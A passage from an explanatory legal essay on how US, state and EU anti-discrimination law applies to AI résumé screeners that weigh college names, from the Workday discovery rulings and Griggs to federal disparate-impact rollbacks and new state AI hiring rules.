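The last row is relevant to the employer's defence of business necessity. A vendor usually can't supply that evidence because it doesn't know how well its customers' hires performed.

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman and colleagues report. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. If Workday has tested how its tools respond to HBCUs, the plaintiffs may never see the results.

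Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. She found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had legal control of the data, even though its contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

The plaintiffs won access to reports on the makeup of Workday's workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports might show that Workday knew of possible racial or sex disparities, but standard workforce reports don't list employees' colleges. The plaintiffs have told other companies that they don't need applicants' names, but they would need the names of applicants' colleges for a claim about HBCUs.

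The privilege ruling covers Workday's own tests, so the plaintiffs could still ask for access to the software and run a counterfactual résumé test. They would replace Morehouse on Mobley's résumé with a comparable predominantly white institution. They would need the version and settings an employer used when it rejected him, because a newer version might not treat the two colleges as the older one did.

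## Rules on proxies and on preferring HBCU graduates

A plaintiff who proves how a screener treats Morehouse must also show that the law forbids it. Title VII doesn't list the college on a résumé among its protected traits, so whether an employer can lawfully use it depends on how closely the college is tied to race or sex, why the employer uses it, and whether it helps predict performance. It is unlawful to reject HBCU graduates because they are probably Black, and generally unlawful to choose them for that reason. The law is much less clear about a model that favours them without the employer intending it.

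### Griggs and an Ivy League filter

The leading case on educational requirements is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's steam station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees when the case began, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black employees to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high school diploma to transfer out of the department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department.

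In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. At those rates, Black men would meet a diploma requirement at about 0.35 times the rate of white men. The company had never seriously studied whether people with diplomas did the work better. A vice president testified only that the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions.

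The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers the consequences of a hiring practice, not just the motive, and that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

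An employer that defends an Ivy-only filter by saying it brings in better people makes the same argument as the vice president. The words "for the position in question" make the defence harder still, because evidence that Ivy graduates make better research scientists would not justify using the same filter for sales trainees.

But the plaintiff must first reach that stage, which is harder than it was in Griggs. Title VII does not protect social class, so the claim has to concern a protected trait. Race is the most likely one, since all eight Ivy League universities admit both men and women.

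Whether the filter has a racial impact depends on the applicants and on who is compared with whom. If Ivy graduates apply in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of the pass rates for groups A and B is

$$\frac{\text{A's share of Ivy students} \,/\, \text{A's share of applicants}}{\text{B's share of Ivy students} \,/\, \text{B's share of applicants}}$$

Suppose that 12% of applicants are Black, as in national enrolment, and that a filter passes only Ivy League graduates. Black students made up about 11% of the Ivy League's first-years in 2023. If they made up the same share of the graduates who applied, Black applicants would pass at 0.91 times the rate for everyone else. In 2024 their share of first-years was 8%, which would lower the ratio to 0.64. The same filter could therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule for the 2023 entrants and fail it for the 2024 entrants.

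The gap is much wider when Black applicants are compared with the group selected at the highest rate, as the rule requires. Asian students were 32% of the 2024 first-years. If they made up 8% of the applicants (an invented figure), Black applicants would pass at only 0.17 times the Asian rate. These calculations are rough because national enrolment includes two-year colleges and a real applicant pool could look quite different, so a plaintiff would need the employer's own records.

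An employer could not defend the filter by favouring Black applicants later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a pass-fail test with a disparate impact, because the applicants it screened out still lost their chance at the job.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped supporting claims of this kind. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". L&E Global's *USA* (2025) points out the limits of that phrase. A president can tell agencies what to enforce but can't repeal a statute. The employment law group also expected guidance on equal access to jobs for people with and without a college education. That guidance would concern whether applicants have a degree, not which college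 awarded it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. In September 2025, news reports said the EEOC would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to the office of Rep. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out the administration's legal theory in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. Nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so the office argues that if unequal results alone could make employers liable, they would protect themselves by making choices based on race. It concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if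 disparate impact is used to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit if it used the results. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

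The office derives three limits from this theory. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and must identify an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An Ivy-only filter would probably survive under these limits. The office presumes that SAT scores are related to any job, and an employer could argue that an Ivy degree is a convenient substitute for a high score. The work-sample test in the opening section's invented example would help a plaintiff only if it worked as well as the filter and cost no more.

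Former EEOC leaders have published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that the *Ricci* majority dealt with the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact without finding either unconstitutional. But the office has more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited a similar part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office argues that the same limit should apply to Title VII.

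The concern that employers will resort to quotas is serious. But the proposed solution is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, because presuming that a practice is job-related relieves employers of a burden that Congress deliberately gave them. The office's list of presumptively job-related requirements even includes high school graduation, which the Supreme Court rejected as a requirement in Griggs. The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is true, but the Court did not rely on any such intent in its decision.

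The opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it is the department's interpretation and does not amend Title VII.

The EEOC has meanwhile been withdrawing its own rules and guidance. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July it had proposed to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of employees at companies with 100 or more staff (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On December 8, Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reported that the commission had approved the change by 2 votes to 1. The companies' reports sort staff into ten broad job categories and don't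 cover their colleges, so they could not reveal a college penalty, but they could point investigators to a company with very few Black professionals.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures matter more for résumé screening. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978, and they contain the four-fifths rule and the accepted methods for showing that a selection procedure predicts performance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted its plan to rescind the guidelines for White House review. The EEOC's published timetable had the rescission taking effect in January 2027, so the guidelines are apparently still in force in December 2026. The EEOC's withdrawal would not change how the other agencies apply them.

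### What private plaintiffs can still do

Rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and state agencies can still enforce their own laws. The employment law firm Ogletree stresses that the statute itself contains both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence, so both remain when the EEOC withdraws its guidelines.

An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing. If the agency declines to pursue the charge, the applicant can still go to court, but without the agency's help. An EEOC investigator can demand records from an employer before a lawsuit is filed, while a private plaintiff must first survive a motion to dismiss and then pay for lawyers and statisticians. A disparate impact claim can win back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, so few lawyers will take one for a single applicant.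 This is one reason the pending cases seek to represent large groups.

Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines could also hurt employers. The guidelines gave employers that followed them a recognised way to prove that a screener was job-related. Ogletree points out that without the guidelines, employers still need that proof but have no official method for producing it. Courts may keep applying the guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research and earlier rulings. The firm therefore advises employers to keep their validation records and to analyse their hiring data under attorney-client privilege. This is sensible advice for employers, but it could leave rejected applicants with even less evidence.

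In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping the old civil rights standard, under which any screening device is judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A model that scores colleges can be tested against that standard even if nobody can explain its weights. The employer needs to show that the scores predict job performance, and that they predict it better when the model includes the college than when it doesn't.

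### The Justice Department on choosing institutions

The administration has made it harder to challenge a preference for Ivy graduates and has warned against preferences that favour minority applicants. Its fullest statement on proxies is the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*, a nine-page memorandum from the attorney general to all federal agencies, dated July 29, 2025.

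The department defines an unlawful proxy as a neutral-looking criterion that a federally funded organisation intentionally adopts as a substitute for race, sex or another protected trait. A criterion meets this definition if the organisation chose it either because it correlates with the trait or to help or harm people who have the trait.

One of the department's examples of "potentially unlawful" proxies is recruiting from particular places or institutions "chosen primarily because of their racial or ethnic composition" instead of for other legitimate reasons. The guidance does not mention HBCUs, but recruiting at Howard because most of its students are Black fits this example, while recruiting there because it trains the engineers a company needs does not. The example covers only racial and ethnic composition, but the general definition of proxies also includes sex, so it would apply to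 an employer that recruited at Smith to hire women.

The memorandum mainly addresses organisations that receive federal money, such as universities, hospitals and state agencies, and lists practices that could lead them to lose their grants. The department adds that private employers covered by discrimination law should review it too. Title VII still applies to companies that have no federal grants to lose.

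The department calls the guidance's recommended practices "non-binding suggestions", and Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes the whole memorandum as non-binding. But Mayer Brown's *DOJ Defines “Illegal DEI,” Warns Recipients of Federal Funds to Take Notice* (2025) calls it a likely roadmap for investigations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from organisations that obtained federal funds dishonestly. An organisation could face such a claim if it certified that it did not discriminate and then recruited by race.

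The recommendations go further than the definition. The department advises organisations to check neutral criteria for "proxy effects" before adopting them and to document legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with race or sex. Taken literally, this advice applies to an Ivy-only filter as much as to an HBCU recruiting programme. An employer that examined its preference for Princeton graduates might find that, like Duke Power, it had no good evidence that its requirement predicted job performance.

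### Does recruiting at HBCUs widen the pool or select by race?

Defenders of HBCU recruiting argue that it gives more people the chance to apply and takes nothing away from anyone else. For example, an employer that has always visited the same twenty colleges, hardly any of them HBCUs, might add Howard and North Carolina A&T to the list and then judge every applicant by the same standard. Students of any race can attend its recruiting events, and nearly three in ten HBCU students are not Black. The employer may also have good business reasons, such as a shortage of engineers or a new office nearby.

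Critics reply that the employer has still chosen the colleges because of their students' race. Recruiting budgets are limited, so a visit to Howard may replace one to another college, whose students then lose an opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel considers a neutral measure to be intentional discrimination if its aim is to change the racial balance. Part of this argument has support in *Griggs*, where the Court said that Title VII forbids a discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court confirmed that white and other majority-group plaintiffs don't face a higher standard of proof in disparate treatment cases.

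Much depends on whether the employer favours HBCU graduates only in recruitment or also in selection. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply from a firm's usual campuses for 100 jobs. A recruiting event at Howard brings in another 100 applicants, who are on average as qualified as the rest.

| Policy (all numbers invented) | Hired from the usual campuses | Hired from Howard |
|---|---|---|
| No event at Howard | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | None applied |
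| Event, with the same standard for everyone | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Event, with extra points for Howard graduates | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The other applicants lose nine jobs because of the event, but to competitors who met the same standard. They lose another eleven because of the extra points. Their hiring rate is then 0.4 times that of the Howard applicants, solely because of the college's name. The wider-pool argument is a good defence of the event (middle row) but doesn't justify the extra points (bottom row).

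Even the middle row carries some risk if the firm chose Howard because of its students' race. In the Justice Department's example, the test is whether race was the *primary* reason for choosing an institution. Title VII is stricter in one respect, because under the 1991 Act race need only be "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if the employer had other reasons too. An employer that records a shortage of engineers as its reason for visiting Howard would have trouble defending itself if its emails discussed a target for Black hires. But a student elsewhere who could have applied online would struggle to show that the event at Howard caused any harm.

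Employers could once also defend themselves by showing good-faith reliance on the EEOC's 1979 guidelines, which described when a voluntary affirmative action plan could take account of race or sex, for instance after the employer's own analysis had found an actual or potential adverse impact. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines in July 2026. Employers can no longer use this defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court approved a voluntary plan that took account of sex, and the EEOC can't overturn that decision. But an employer that relied on the decision today would risk a lawsuit in which the federal government opposed it.

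The safest way to recruit at HBCUs is therefore to choose them by a rule that applies to every college. For example, a firm might visit all colleges within 200 miles that award more than 50 computer science degrees a year. The firm has to choose the rule for reasons other than race, since the guidance also covers neutral criteria chosen for their racial results. If Howard meets the rule, the firm has a reason to recruit there that is unrelated to race, and it may also find colleges its old list missed.

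### When a model favours HBCU graduates by accident

Neither argument fits a model that favours HBCU graduates without being instructed to, as the open models did in the experiment with Howard and Morehouse. The wider-pool argument is about recruiting, but the model scores people who have already applied, as in the bottom row of the table. The objection about selecting by race doesn't fit easily either, because no person chose Howard for its racial makeup. The Justice Department's definition of an unlawful proxy covers only criteria that someone adopted intentionally.

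A rejected white applicant from Georgetown could argue that the software made the employer's decision and did so because of race, regardless of what the managers knew. The evidence that editing a model's representation of race removes most of the preference would support this argument. But Title VII forbids discrimination because of the individual's own race. The model would have given a Black applicant with the same résumé, and no name on it, the same score, and it would have given a white Howard graduate the extra credit. No court appears to have decided whether a model's use of race can count as disparate treatment when no person intended it.

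Disparate impact does not require intent, and the Office of Legal Counsel says it protects majority groups as well as minorities. A white plaintiff could therefore challenge a preference for HBCU graduates, but would have trouble proving a racial impact because the effect is so small. Only one Black applicant in eleven comes from an HBCU, so even the largest average gap in the experiment, 7.6 points, would raise the interview rate for Black applicants as a whole by only about 0.7 points. White applicants would still get interviews at about 0.99 times the Black rate. A Black plaintiff challenging an HBCU penalty of that size would have the same trouble. The result would differ at an employer that draws many of its applicants from HBCUs.

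The employer's position changes once it knows about the preference. If it keeps the model because it likes the resulting racial mix, the preference becomes a deliberate racial choice. Intent is much harder to prove if the employer keeps the model because replacing it would be expensive. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court distinguishes between acting because of an effect on a group and acting in spite of it, and a court might well make the same distinction here.

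Removing the preference could itself be discrimination under the Office of Legal Counsel's theory, which covers an employer that changes a neutral procedure in order to alter the racial balance. Ricci is an example, but there New Haven threw out exam results after the firefighters had studied for the exam and taken it. An employer that removes all college names before it scores anyone does not upset applicants' expectations in that way. If it had tested the model and found that college names did not improve its predictions, it would also have a better reason than racial balance. It should record that reason and remove Princeton's name as well as Howard's.

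### State rules on proxies

State law now matters more to applicants because several states have adopted rules for automated hiring while federal agencies are pulling back. Three of the four states considered here have rules in force that could apply to college names, though none of these rules is specific to colleges.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground. It also requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. The amendment separately bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. That ban does not mention colleges, and an employer could argue that the legislature left them out deliberately. But the first rule depends on the system's effect, whatever input caused it. If a screener's treatment of HBCUs led it to reject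 a disproportionate share of Black applicants, they could rely on that rule without arguing that the college was a proxy.

California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in effect since October 1, 2025, come closest to a general rule on proxies. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, and they forbid selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate, subject to the usual defences. Unlike the Justice Department's definition, this one does not require intent.

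Whether "HBCU graduate" is closely correlated with race depends on the measure. Black students make up 71% of students at HBCUs and 11% elsewhere, which suggests a close connection. But so few students attend HBCUs that, across all US college students, the correlation coefficient between attending one and being Black is only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first measure makes more sense here because a screener judges one applicant at a time. By that measure, a Smith degree is an even clearer proxy for sex. An Ivy League degree is not a close proxy for race or sex, so a challenge to an Ivy-only filter would have to rest on the filter's actual effects.

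California also requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Evidence of whether they tested for bias is relevant to a claim or a defence, so employers have a reason to run counterfactual résumé tests, which New York City's audit law doesn't require.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover both automated hiring tools and older methods, and an employer can be liable for a tool that another company built. The rules treat a college preference as a neutral practice, so its legality depends on whom it excludes and whether the employer can justify it. If an Ivy-only filter rejects an applicant in Newark, a state agency may be willing to investigate even if the EEOC is not.

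Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024, but employers have not had to comply with it. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A rejected Howard graduate would be helped by an explanation that the college had counted, but if it mentioned only "education", the graduate could not tell whether the problem was the degree, the subject or the college's name.

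### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The Act does not mention colleges, but it requires developers of these systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. For a ranking model trained on past hiring, that examination should cover any preference for particular universities that acts as a proxy for sex or ethnic origin.

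Under the EU AI Act, employers must monitor how a hiring system works, tell candidates that they are using it and assign trained people to oversee it. Where employers control the input data, they must also make sure that it is relevant to the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably ask why a university's name is relevant to a warehouse job. Rejected candidates can in many cases ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people inside the EU use the system's output, so an American firm that screens applicants for its Paris office may be covered.

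These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, so they do not appear to bind employers yet. The act's outright prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include most uses of AI to infer emotions at work, but not the scoring of universities. Until the duties begin, a European applicant who suspects a biased preference for certain universities has to rely mainly on older equality law, which forbids indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin. As under Title VII, coming from a poor family is not enough for a claim.
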